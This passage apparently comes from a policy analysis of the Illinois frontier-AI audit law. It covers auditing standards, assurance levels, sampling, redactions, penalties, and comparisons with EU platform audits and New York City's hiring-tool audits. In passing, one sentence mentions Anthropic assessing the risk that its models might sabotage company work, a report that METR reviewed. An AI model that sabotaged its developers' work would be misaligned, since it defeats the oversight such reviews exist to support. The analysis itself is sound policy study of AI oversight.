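If the developer still refuses without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an adverse inference. The two financial auditing standards they cite, ISA 705 and AS 3105, are milder. Under both, an auditor that can't get enough evidence qualifies its opinion or, if the gap is serious enough, declines to give one, but it doesn't conclude that the missing documents prove a violation.

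An Illinois auditor could do the same, because its report must describe the nature of the information it reviewed. The auditor could write that it requested the messages and didn't receive them. A developer would probably rather hand over the messages than publish a report with that disclosure.

### The objection that no standards exist

NetChoice, a technology trade association, opposed the audit in testimony to the House Executive Committee on May 26. Its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that developers would face a penalty of up to $3 million if they could not find auditors, who did not yet exist, to carry out "undefined audits against non-existent standards." The association said extra time would not help because the bill contained no process for developing the standards.

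TechNet had already raised this objection, and other trade groups agreed. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) wrote to Senator Edly-Allen that there was no consensus on which standards auditors should follow. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) wrote to Governor Pritzker on June 5, after the bill had passed, and asked for a feasibility study first (*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)*, 2026). It cited Virginia, which had told a state agency to study whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license organizations to verify AI systems.

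The objection confuses safety standards, which specify how safe a model must be, with auditing standards, which cover how to plan the work, gather evidence and report the results. No agreed safety standard exists for catastrophic risk, but the Illinois audit doesn't need a general one because most of what the auditor checks comes from the developer's own framework. NetChoice was also wrong that the bill had no standards for what audits should assess, since Section 10(d) directs the auditor to assess compliance with Section 10.

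The trade groups are right that nobody has yet settled how to apply general auditing standards to a frontier AI framework. Nobody has agreed on how many test records to inspect or when a missed safeguard becomes material, so two competent firms could examine the same developer and reach different conclusions. This makes the first audits less reliable and harder to compare, but they can still be done.

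The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replied that developers and auditors have until 2028 to prepare, and that the law would encourage people to develop the missing expertise and methods. It suggested that the Agency could publish non-binding guidance on what counts as an adequate audit. This seems a sensible use of the Agency's limited powers, because even a few pages on sampling, interviews and materiality would make the first reports easier to compare.

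CCIA's proposed study would not have directly answered the Illinois question. By its own account, the Virginia study concerns organizations that would assess AI systems against standards for preventing injury and property damage, which is much harder than checking whether a company followed its own procedures. Waiting for a study would also give auditing firms little reason to develop methods, since few companies would have to buy audits. But if audits start early and the first reports are superficial, later auditors may copy them.

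### A phrase from a different bill

NetChoice also criticized a ban on deploying models that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk." It asked whether a 0.1% or a 0.01% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable.

The Act contains no such ban. The phrase isn't in Section 10 of Amendment 1 or 2 either, according to the Illinois General Assembly's texts. The House passed the Senate's version unchanged, so the bill before the committee on May 26 had the same wording that Pritzker later signed.

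The phrase comes from SB 3261, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which Edly-Allen had sponsored earlier in the year. The bill used it three times, requiring developers to write a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if it worked, put safeguards in place against that risk, and not use or deploy a model that posed it. It also defined child safety risk partly in terms of "severe emotional distress," another phrase that NetChoice criticized and that isn't in SB 315. NetChoice probably reused comments on the earlier bill. A week later, NetChoice's *Veto Request Letter to Gov. Pritzker on Illinois SB 315* (2026) repeated the objection about standards but dropped the passage on definitions.

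The mistake matters because the rule in SB 3261 would have required auditors to decide how much risk was too much, which SB 315 does not. NetChoice's complaint about "meaningful human oversight" was stronger, because the Act uses the phrase in its definition of catastrophic risk without explaining it. But auditors would rarely have to apply the phrase themselves, since they mostly check whether the developer made the assessments it promised.

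### Standards an auditor could borrow

In the United States, "generally accepted auditing standards" usually means the rules for auditing financial statements, which the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets for most private companies. Those rules can't apply literally to an AI framework, because it isn't a financial statement. The legislature presumably meant their general principles, such as planning the work, gathering enough evidence and documenting it.

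The AICPA also has attestation standards, which accountants use to report on other subjects, including whether an organization complied with a particular law. ISAE 3000, an international standard for similar work, covers assurance on almost anything except past financial statements. An accounting firm could use either for an Illinois audit without waiting for an AI-specific standard.

Both require suitable criteria, meaning that different auditors could apply them to the same facts and reach reasonably consistent results. "Complete the biological test before release" probably qualifies, but "apply appropriate safeguards" might not unless the developer has written down what it considers appropriate. Homewood and colleagues expect that reviewers may sometimes have to report that they can't determine compliance, and suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need more detail.

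ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI, requires an organization to set policies, assess risks, assign responsibilities, check its own work and correct problems. Some specialist AI audit firms already check compliance with it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had received a certificate. The standard would help auditors assess a developer's internal controls. However, it contains no thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and a certificate doesn't establish that a developer followed its own framework.

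Evaluators have also begun to write their own rules. Brundage and colleagues describe AEF-1 as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation. It requires evaluators to disclose possible conflicts of interest, including financial dependence, and covers the terms of their access. An Illinois auditor could reasonably treat these standards as part of "best practices."

### Reasonable and limited assurance

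Auditors distinguish between two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough testing to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that "the company complied in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and states only that nothing came to its attention suggesting that the company had failed to comply. An auditor that interviewed two managers and read a few policies might have enough evidence for limited assurance, but it would not have enough for reasonable assurance.

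The Act doesn't specify a level of assurance. Its wording suggests reasonable assurance, because the report must describe "whether" the developer has substantially complied, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. Limited assurance, which states only that the auditor noticed nothing wrong, wouldn't quite establish whether the developer complied. The AICPA's standards also prevent accountants from giving limited assurance on compliance with a law, while ISAE 3000 allows either level. An auditor that isn't an accounting firm wouldn't have to follow the AICPA's standards.

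Brundage and his colleagues propose four more specific "AI Assurance Levels" and roughly estimate the costs themselves. His nonprofit, AVERI, promotes independent AI audits.

| Level | Typical length | Main evidence | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one AI system from outside, some internal documents, the company's statements | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
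| 2, moderate | Months | Deeper access to models, decision records, staff interviews, repeats of some company tests | Problems in areas it didn't sample, deliberate concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, relevant internal communications, continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, surprise inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

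Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI generally and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They didn't consider Levels 3 and 4 feasible in January 2026.

The Illinois audit is closest to Level 2. A Level 1 auditor learns about one AI system and largely trusts the company's account of everything else, so could establish little about a year of compliance across the whole company. A typical Level 2 finding would be that the company followed its release procedure for a particular model, and an Illinois auditor has to establish the same sort of thing. Some parts of Level 2 go further than the Act requires. For example, a Level 2 auditor would attack the model to find weaknesses, while an Illinois auditor may only need to confirm that the developer's staff did so.

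Even in a good Level 2 audit, the auditor assumes that the developer isn't actively deceiving them. If a developer secretly trained a model and kept it off every list it gave the auditor, the auditor could well miss it.

### Turning a framework into tests

A framework usually states broad commitments, which the auditor has to convert into things it can check. Homewood and colleagues describe how a company can do this by listing controls, which are specific procedures meant to fulfil each commitment. In their example, a company wants its safety case (a structured argument that a model is safe) to stay accurate after release. It could assign two people to monitor the safety case, review possible threats every quarter and hold a meeting after each release. The auditor then tests a random sample of these controls.

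Controls make an audit more precise, but they also let the developer choose easy tests. If a developer lists "hold a quarterly meeting" as the only control for keeping a safety case accurate, it can pass by holding four meetings in which nobody reads the safety case. An auditor should therefore first ask whether the controls would fulfill the published commitment if they all worked.

The evidence also varies in strength, and Homewood and colleagues sort it into four types. The table applies these types to a framework that requires a named officer to review every major decision about a model.

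| Type of evidence | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | An organization chart | Somebody has the job of reviewing decisions |
| Procedural | Review forms and approval emails | The reviews left a written record |
| Operational | Interviews, or following one decision from start to finish | How the reviews work in practice |
| Technical | System logs | When each model actually became available |

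The strongest evidence comes from comparing different types. An email might show that the officer approved a release on May 4, while a system log shows that customers had been using the model since May 1. Neither record alone would reveal the problem. Homewood and colleagues include a minimalist option in which the reviewer sees only structural evidence, but this would hardly be enough in Illinois, where the auditor must assess internal controls in detail.

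Employees may not speak openly in interviews if they fear retaliation or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues suggest private, anonymous interviews and a clear explanation of what staff may disclose. The auditor could also choose whom to interview instead of accepting a list from management.

### A sampling example

Suppose the named officer had to review 40 decisions during the year and missed four. The auditor, who doesn't know this, picks some of the 40 at random and looks for evidence that the officer reviewed each one.

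If it picks 10, the other 30 remain unexamined. The chance that one particular missed review is among those 30 is 30/40. If it is, 29 unexamined places remain among 39, so the chance that the next missed review is also unexamined is 29/39, and so on. The chance that the auditor misses all four is:

30/40 × 29/39 × 28/38 × 27/37 ≈ 0.30

For a sample of size n, the formula is C(36, n) / C(40, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the number of samples that contain only properly reviewed decisions divided by the number of possible samples.

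| Decisions sampled | Chance of missing all four lapses |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 20 | 0.05 |
| 30 | 0.002 |
| 37 or more | 0 |

A sample of 10 would therefore include no skipped reviews almost a third of the time, even though the officer skipped a tenth of the 40. If the officer had skipped nine, the chance would still be about 5%.

With only 40 decisions, the auditor should probably check them all. Sampling is more useful for larger sets of records. If staff made 10,000 requests for access to model weights and 1% of the approvals broke the rules, the auditor would need a random sample of about 300 approvals to have a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. An auditor that finds a lapse in a sample should look at more records before deciding how common the problem is.

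Random sampling also treats every decision as equally important. An auditor could instead examine every decision to release a new model and sample only the minor updates. No sample can reveal a decision the developer left off the list. To check that the list of 40 is complete, the auditor could compare it with product announcements, system logs and records of computing use.

### When four lapses defeat substantial compliance

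The officer completed 90% of the required reviews. The Act doesn't specify whether that is substantial compliance, and a percentage alone can't settle it.

An auditor could reasonably conclude that the developer substantially complied if the four missed decisions involved small updates to models the officer had already reviewed, the officer was ill that week, and staff discovered and corrected the mistake before the audit. It would be hard to reach that conclusion if the four decisions were the releases of the company's four most capable models and a senior manager had told staff not to wait for the officer. The number of missed decisions would be the same, but the developer would have skipped the review when it mattered most.

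Courts that apply the idea of substantial compliance to other laws often ask whether someone achieved the law's main purpose despite some defects. For an Illinois auditor, this suggests several questions:

- How dangerous were the models involved?
- Did another safeguard do the same job as the missed review?
- Were the lapses isolated mistakes, or did they have a common cause?
- Did anyone know about them and let them continue, or try to hide them?
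- How good were the other 36 reviews? An officer who approved each one in two minutes may not have reviewed them in any useful sense.

The auditor also has to consider the developer's other duties. A developer that missed four reviews might still substantially comply with Section 10 as a whole if it met those other duties, but the missed reviews could still be a material deviation. Missing even one review of any of the four most capable models would probably be a material deviation.

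An auditor could reduce arguments by setting a numerical threshold for materiality before it starts, because the developer would have more opportunity to argue for a lenient one once the auditor had seen the results. It might treat an error rate above 5% as material for routine procedures and any unexplained lapse as material for major releases. The four lapses in 40, a rate of 10%, would then be material in either case. The Act doesn't require the auditor to set a threshold, but the auditor's report must describe the methodology, so it would be a natural place to publish one.

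### Europe's audits of large online platforms

The nearest legal precedent is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. Article 37 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Cooley compares the Illinois requirement to these audits, and Homewood and colleagues note that the Big Four accounting firms conduct them.

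European auditors have clearer rights of access. A platform must give them all relevant data, let them onto its premises and answer their oral and written questions. It must not hamper or unduly influence the audit. Unlike a European platform, a developer in Illinois could argue that the Act allows it to refuse every interview.

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, also wrote detailed rules on method before the first reports were due. Auditors must aim for reasonable assurance, give a separate conclusion on each duty, explain their criteria and set a materiality threshold. The rules also cover evidence and sampling. Several accounting firms worked under ISAE 3000, the general standard that an Illinois auditor could use. The EU experience weakens NetChoice's claim that an audit can't begin until there is a special standard and a certified profession. But it also supports NetChoice's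 complaint that Illinois has no process for developing a method, because the Agency can't issue binding rules like the Commission's.

For each duty, the auditor's conclusion is "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative." A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several received negative opinions overall. A platform that fails one duty gets the same overall result as one that fails ten, so a negative opinion may be less serious than it sounds. A finding that a developer "substantially complied" could instead hide an important failure behind a generally good record. An Illinois auditor could avoid both problems by voluntarily giving a conclusion on each duty in Section 10.

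The EU system makes some disagreements public. A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to report how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. An auditor that couldn't examine something must explain why. In some of the first reports, auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This caution left readers without an independent view on some of the most disputed questions.

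Article 37 doesn't create a tribunal for disputes over access either. But the Commission can demand information directly from a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue, so a platform has more to lose by obstructing its auditor.

Critics of these audits often say that some of the duties are too vague to test consistently. For example, platforms must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to public health. Auditors have had to develop their own benchmarks for such terms, often starting from those the platform already uses. This gives the platform some influence over how it is tested and makes reports by different auditors hard to compare. Illinois auditors will have the same difficulty with words such as "adequate," and it will probably be greater because each developer also writes its own framework.

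### Access in voluntary reviews of AI companies

AI companies already let some outsiders examine their models, but on terms they negotiate case by case. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessments still rely on public information and products. When developers share more, the public rarely sees the terms and sometimes doesn't learn who the evaluator was. Developers can also influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and whether anyone publishes it.

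For its August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR had more access than an ordinary customer. OpenAI let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a list of questions about how it developed the model. METR still had to rely partly on those answers, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff reviewed and approved the report before publication.

The Illinois Act gives developers no right to approve the auditor's report, though it doesn't prevent them from seeing a draft. Brundage and colleagues recommend letting a company correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. An auditor could do this by recording every change the developer requested and whether the auditor accepted it. The state could then ask for the record if it suspected the developer had softened the findings.

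In October 2025, METR reviewed a report in which Anthropic assessed the risk that its own models might sabotage the company's work or that of others. Anthropic went further than OpenAI by giving METR some information that it left out of the public version. An Illinois auditor will need similar access to unredacted documents. It will also need records of what staff did, because a written risk assessment can't show whether the company followed its procedures.

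Technology may eventually reduce the conflict between access and secrecy. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, has worked with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute to test a system that lets an evaluator and a developer work together without revealing their secrets to each other. According to Brundage and colleagues, these tests had involved only small models not in commercial use. Most auditors will probably still be reading documents at the developer's office in 2028.

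## Reporting the results and enforcing the duty

Section 10(d) of the Act requires the auditor to write a report with seven parts. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and send one to the state. If a developer skips the audit, withholds the report or breaks its own framework, the Attorney General can sue it for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

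### The seven parts of the report

| Required part | What a reader can learn |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer has substantially complied with Section 10 | The auditor's overall conclusion |
| Any material deviations, with an explanation, the rationale and recommendations | What went wrong, why, and how the developer could comply better |
| A detailed assessment of internal controls, including the authority of senior staff | Whether the developer is likely to keep complying |
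| A list of the people involved in the audit | Whether the team had the right expertise |
| Procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts those people have | Which personal ties might have influenced the work |
| The methodology and the nature of the information reviewed | How much evidence supports the conclusion |
| The lead auditor's signature | Which individual vouches for the results |

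The overall conclusion, which most readers will look at first, may be the least informative part of the audit report, because two auditors could use "substantially complied" to describe very different records of compliance.

The auditor has to describe deviations only if they are material. If a report describes none, the auditor found none it considered important, but the developer may still have broken some promises. For example, an auditor might find that staff finished three of 200 risk reviews a week late, judge this immaterial and leave it out.

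When a report describes a deviation, the reason for it can be as useful as the description. Suppose a developer released a model two days before finishing a promised cybersecurity test. It may have hurried because the new model fixed a dangerous flaw in the old one, or because a competitor was about to launch a product. A reader who knows the reason can better judge whether the developer will deviate again.

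The auditor must assess internal controls even if it found no deviations, so that assessment should be the most interesting part of a clean report. If the auditor reports that the safety officer reviewed all 12 releases and delayed two, for example, the officer probably has real authority. The reader learns almost nothing if the auditor reports only that the company has a safety officer.

The Act doesn't require the auditor to give the qualifications or past employers of the people it lists, but a journalist could look them up. The rule on conflicts of interest has a larger gap. It covers the conflicts of "any personnel involved in the audit," so an auditing firm could argue that it doesn't have to disclose its own conflicts, such as a $50 million consulting contract with the developer.

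The methodology helps a reader decide how far to trust the rest of the audit report. In the earlier example of an officer who skipped four of 40 required reviews, an auditor who checked only 10 had a 30% chance of finding no lapses. A reader can calculate that chance only if the auditor discloses the sample size and the number of decisions the sample came from. The Act doesn't expressly require either figure.

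### Publishing the report

Once an auditor delivers its report, the developer has 30 days to post it online, with any redactions, together with a "high-level summary" of what the auditor found. It must also send the redacted copy to the Agency and the Attorney General.

The Act doesn't specify who writes the summary, so the developer will presumably write it. A developer could claim that an auditor had "confirmed our strong safety practices" when the report describes three material deviations. That would probably violate the ban on materially misleading statements about compliance with the framework. Anyone could also spot the discrepancy by comparing the summary with the report, unless the developer had redacted the deviations.

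The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, and the Act doesn't address drafts. A developer that has read a critical draft could argue that it hasn't yet received "the audit report." It could also dismiss the auditor before the final version arrives and hire another one. If the second auditor completed a proper audit, the developer would have a good argument that it had complied, and the Act wouldn't require it to tell anyone about the first auditor. A developer could avoid suspicion by disclosing any change of auditor and the reason for it.

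The Act also doesn't specify how long the report must stay on the website. The developer must keep an unredacted copy "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years," but it isn't clear which model this means. If it means the models the audit covered, a developer that retires the last of them in 2030 could destroy the copy in 2035. If it means any frontier model, a developer that always has one deployed can never destroy the copy.

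### What the developer may redact

The developer decides what to redact, but Section 10(g) allows only redactions necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with federal or state law.

Suppose an auditor finds that a safeguard meant to stop a model from helping people make biological weapons didn't work, and describes how to get around it. The developer could justifiably redact the method to protect the public. Removing the finding itself would be harder to justify, although the developer might argue that announcing a broken safeguard invites people to exploit it. That argument would be reasonable until the safeguard was repaired, but the Act doesn't require the developer to restore the text afterward.

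The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction in the published version, as far as the reason for the redaction allows, and keep the redacted information for five years. For example, the developer could explain that it removed two paragraphs about the storage of model weights because they identify equipment a thief could target, but labeling every redaction "confidential" would not be enough.

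The developer redacts the audit report after the auditor has signed it, so the auditor can't review those redactions. The next year's auditor can check them, because it is entitled to see unredacted documents, including the previous audit report. A developer that hid a damaging finding in 2028 without good reason would therefore risk exposure in 2029, if the new auditor thought to check.

### What the state can be sure of seeing

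The Act never entitles the state to an unredacted audit report. The developer must send the Agency and the Attorney General a redacted copy. Either office may then request access to the report, but only "with redactions," which are allowed on the same grounds as in the public version. It is therefore puzzling that Section 15 exempts "any unredacted version" in either office's possession from public records requests.

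Both clauses were already in Amendment 2. The exemption may be left over from a plan to give the state fuller access, since Amendment 1 would have let the state read almost the whole report. The same list contains another apparent mistake. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30," but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20, and Section 30 has nothing to do with employees. Those rules were in Section 30 of HB 4705, Representative Didech's earlier bill.

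The exemption could also prevent competitors from using public records requests to get unredacted reports. The state might have such a report because a developer shared it voluntarily or because the Attorney General obtained it in a lawsuit.

The Attorney General could use the exemption to argue for more access. Section 10(g) allows only necessary redactions, and a redaction that is necessary in a public document may be unnecessary in a copy that the state can keep secret. A developer would then have to give the Attorney General a fuller version than it gives the public. This reading would also explain why the Act has a separate clause on access, which otherwise adds little to the duty to send a copy. But the clause specifies redactions, and a developer would reply that the legislature would have written "unredacted" if it had meant that.

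The Act guarantees the state access only to what the public sees. Other proposals would give the state the full report and the public much less. The table compares the Act with HB 4705, as introduced in the Illinois General Assembly, and with Senator Gounardes's bill to restore audits in New York, which the New York State Senate (2026) has not passed.

| | The Act | HB 4705 | Gounardes's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
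| What the public must get | A summary and a redacted report | Nothing from the audit | A summary, which the auditor publishes |
| What the state may see | The redacted report | The full report, on request | The full report, on request |
| Must the auditor report on the developer's redactions? | Not separately | Yes | Yes |

Researchers and journalists benefit from Illinois's choice to have a redacted report published, but an official who suspects a developer of hiding a violation can't simply ask to read the redacted parts. Illinois could have also let the state inspect the full report.

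### Whether the Attorney General can get the rest

The Act doesn't give the Attorney General power to subpoena documents, but it preserves powers under other laws. Illinois's consumer fraud law, for example, lets the Attorney General subpoena records when investigating suspected deceptive business practices. That power might be enough if a developer had advertised a safety test it never ran, but it would less clearly apply if the developer had skipped an internal review and made no public claim about it.

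Once the Attorney General sues, the ordinary rules of civil lawsuits let each side demand relevant documents from the other. A court could order the developer to hand over the unredacted report and forbid the state from disclosing it. The Attorney General could also ask for the auditor's notes. But the Attorney General needs some evidence to justify suing, and the only evidence might be in the redacted passages.

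An employee could fill this gap. The Act protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they tell the Attorney General that the developer has violated the Act, if they have reasonable cause to believe it. An employee who had read the full audit report could explain what the published version left out. The state's investigative powers therefore help it follow up a lead much more than they help it find one.

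### Which failures the state can punish

Section 25 lets the Attorney General seek a penalty from a large frontier developer that:

- fails to publish or transmit a document the Act requires, or publishes one that doesn't comply with the Act;
- makes a prohibited false or misleading statement;
- fails to have a third party perform the independent audit;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
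- fails to comply with its own framework.

The first item should cover excessive redactions, because a report with unjustified gaps isn't a compliant document. The list omits some duties. A developer that destroyed its unredacted audit report too early would violate Section 10, but Section 25 doesn't clearly provide a penalty for that. Section 25 also doesn't mention retaliation against whistleblowers, although employees may have remedies under other laws.

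A developer that receives a critical audit report has still done what Section 10(d) requires, and it owes no penalty for the audit itself if it publishes the report on time. But the report may be evidence that the developer broke another requirement. If the auditor found that the developer released a model without a test its framework required, the Attorney General can sue the developer for failing to comply with the framework. The state would have to prove the failure in court, where the developer could argue that the auditor misread the framework or overlooked a record.

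A clean report doesn't protect the developer from a lawsuit. The auditor reports on substantial compliance and material deviations, but Section 25 penalizes any failure to comply with the framework, and the size of the penalty depends on how severe the failure is. A developer could pass its audit and still owe a small penalty for a lapse the auditor considered minor, though the Attorney General is unlikely to hear of such a lapse or spend much effort on it.

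An audit can also be bad because the auditor did it poorly. The Act has no penalty for auditors, even if they sign a report they know to be false. The developer might be liable instead, if the work was so superficial or the auditor so compromised that the developer never had an independent audit "as required by subsection (d)." If an auditor spent two days reading documents and interviewed nobody, the Attorney General could argue that this wasn't consistent with generally accepted auditing standards, but would need an expert witness to show what a proper audit involves. A developer deceived by its auditor could sue for breach of contract, but a developer that wanted a lenient report would have no reason to.

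### The size of the penalties

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $128,000 a minute, so its revenue would equal the maximum penalty for a first violation in about 8 minutes and the maximum for a later one in about 23.

Nolan reported that Anthropic had an operating loss in the quarter despite this revenue, but the penalties would still be tiny compared with its other costs. They would be larger relative to revenue for a smaller developer. A company with annual revenue just over $500 million, the lowest that could make it subject to the audit, would take in $1 million in about 18 hours and $3 million in a little over two days.

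The total penalty depends on how a court counts violations, which the Act doesn't explain. If an officer skipped four required reviews, the Attorney General could describe this as one failure to comply with the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If each skipped review is a separate violation, the maximum is $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million. A developer would argue that the $3 million maximum for a "subsequent" violation applies only after a court has already penalized it.

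Even on the stricter count, it would take 58 violations at the maximum penalty to reach 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. The European Union can fine online platforms up to 6% of their annual revenue, which would be about $4.1 billion for a company with revenue of $17 billion every quarter.

The first penalty might cost less than the audit, if Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $1 million or more for an audit is right. A developer could then save money in the first year by refusing to be audited, but the savings would probably disappear in the second year, when the maximum penalty rises to $3 million. A company that openly refused would also attract much more attention than one that received a mildly critical report.

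At the signing ceremony, Attorney General Kwame Raoul acknowledged that some people might consider $3 million too little, but called it "a beginning step," according to Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois*. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million (Willkie, 2025) and let the state ask a court for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it. New York later reduced the maximums to the ones Illinois uses. The Illinois Act doesn't mention injunctions, so it is unclear whether the Attorney General could use it to make a developer complete an audit or delay a release.

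### Pressure from customers, investors and other lawsuits

The published report may influence a developer more than the penalties do. A bank that buys access to an AI model could require in its contract that the developer pass the Illinois audit every year, and reserve the right to cancel if it doesn't. If a developer of Anthropic's size lost 0.1% of its quarterly revenue to such cancellations, the loss would be $17 million, more than five times the maximum penalty for a repeated violation.

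Investors have a similar interest. Anthropic's revenue figure comes from a filing for a planned public share sale, and companies that mislead buyers of their shares can face expensive lawsuits. A developer that told investors it followed its safety framework could face such a lawsuit if an audit report later described three years of skipped tests.

The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. A person injured by a cyberattack that a model carried out could still sue the developer for negligence. The audit report could help them show that the developer knew a safeguard was missing and didn't add it.

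These pressures have limits. Only a few companies sell the most capable models, and a customer that depends on one of them may not leave over a report about that company's review procedures. If every developer's first report describes some deviations, customers may start to see them as normal. The threat of private lawsuits can also backfire by giving developers a reason to redact more, choose a lenient auditor or keep a bad report from becoming final.

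### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City already has a law that relies on annual independent audits, published results and modest penalties, and it has worked poorly. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants or decide on promotions. An employer must hire an independent auditor every year to check the tool for racial and gender bias, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify applicants that it uses the tool. The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

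In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find these audits. In the fall of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers checked what the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything. In total, they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, only 14 had posted an audit.

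The researchers couldn't tell whether any of those employers were breaking the law, although about 95% of them might appear to be. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could use the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how much their managers relied on the scores. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and outsiders have no way to check.

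Wright and colleagues listed seven possible reasons why they might find nothing from an employer. The employer might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided that the law didn't apply, or might still be looking for an auditor. It might also have kept an audit secret, sent its notices by email, or put the documents somewhere hard to find. The researchers called this uncertainty "null compliance." Of the 26 employers that answered their emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool wasn't covered.

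Some employers seem to have hidden unfavorable results. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for audits of tools the law covered and then decided not to post the audits. Another employer posted a report with "impact ratios" below 0.8 for two groups but later took it down. An impact ratio is a group's success rate divided by that of the most successful group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screening, the ratio for women is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8.

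An employer can have a rational reason to pay for an audit and hide it. Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit biased tools, so a bad result doesn't violate it. But a bad result could help someone sue the employer under federal discrimination law, and the damages could far exceed the city's penalties. A developer in Illinois could have the same reason to hide a report that described a missing safeguard.

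Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and concluded that the law had failed to create an effective system of audits. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later found more reports but confirmed that they were hard to use. They spent hundreds of hours collecting 44 reports that covered 116 audits, and found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. Many reports lacked information about applicants' race or sex, and the missing data could have concealed bias. Some employers and auditors erased earlier results by posting each new report at the same web address.

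The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025, New York's state comptroller, who audits government agencies, called the enforcement of the law "ineffective." DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes two tests. The comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with questions about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. They also re-examined 32 companies' published audits and found at least 17 potential problems, while the department's own review had found one. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

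### Where the Illinois Act is tighter

Illinois should have much less trouble working out who needs an audit. Coverage depends on computing power and revenue, and a developer can't avoid it by changing how much its managers rely on a piece of software. If a company on the Agency's public list of large developers has published no audit report by the end of 2029, people will know which company to question. A developer could still wrongly decide that it isn't covered and never file, but a company with a famous AI model would find it hard to do this unnoticed.

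The Act also requires more publication than New York City, where employers have to post only a summary. Illinois developers must post the report itself, including its methodology. They must also send copies to two state offices, so they can't erase an old report by posting a new one. The public should be able to request the state's copy, because the exemption in Section 15 names only unredacted versions. Another exemption, for "materials" that the auditor prepares, probably doesn't cover the redacted report, even though its wording could, because it would make little sense to keep secret a document that the developer must publish.

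A bad result also has clearer legal consequences in Illinois than in New York City, where auditors measure bias that the audit law doesn't forbid. An Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has met duties that the Act itself imposes, so the Attorney General can act directly on the findings. This makes the audit more useful to the state but gives the developer more reason to hide a bad report.

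The Illinois penalties are not clearly tougher than those in New York City's Local Law 144. An employer that ignored the city law for a year could owe up to $547,500 for a single violation, at $1,500 a day. A frontier developer that ignored the Illinois audit for a year might owe $1 million, although it is probably a far larger company. Because Section 25 has no daily penalty, a developer that is already late also has less reason to hurry than an employer under the city law.

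The Act also doesn't require anyone to read the audit reports, though the Agency and the Attorney General must review the critical safety incident reports that developers submit. The Agency's annual report to the legislature doesn't have to mention the audit reports either. New York City's experience suggests this could be a serious weakness, since a department there did review audits and still missed most of the potential problems. But with so few reports a year, the Agency could probably use some of the fees it collects from developers to hire an expert to read each one closely.

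### Signs of a weak report

A good audit might have one or two of these features, but several together would be a reason to doubt a clean conclusion:

- The methodology has no numbers. A reader should be able to learn how many releases, reviews or access records there were and how many the auditor checked.
- The evidence consists mostly of policies and interviews with managers, with no system logs or records of particular decisions.
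- The auditor doesn't explain what it would have considered a material deviation.
- The report gives one conclusion for all the developer's models together, which could hide a failure involving the most dangerous one.
- The section on internal controls lists job titles and committees but gives no example of anyone delaying or changing a release.
- The auditor repeats the company's explanation for a deviation without describing any attempt to check it.
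- The auditor doesn't mention whether the developer refused any requests for documents or interviews, or how the security restrictions affected its work.
- Most of the redactions are in the findings, and they all have the same one-line justification.
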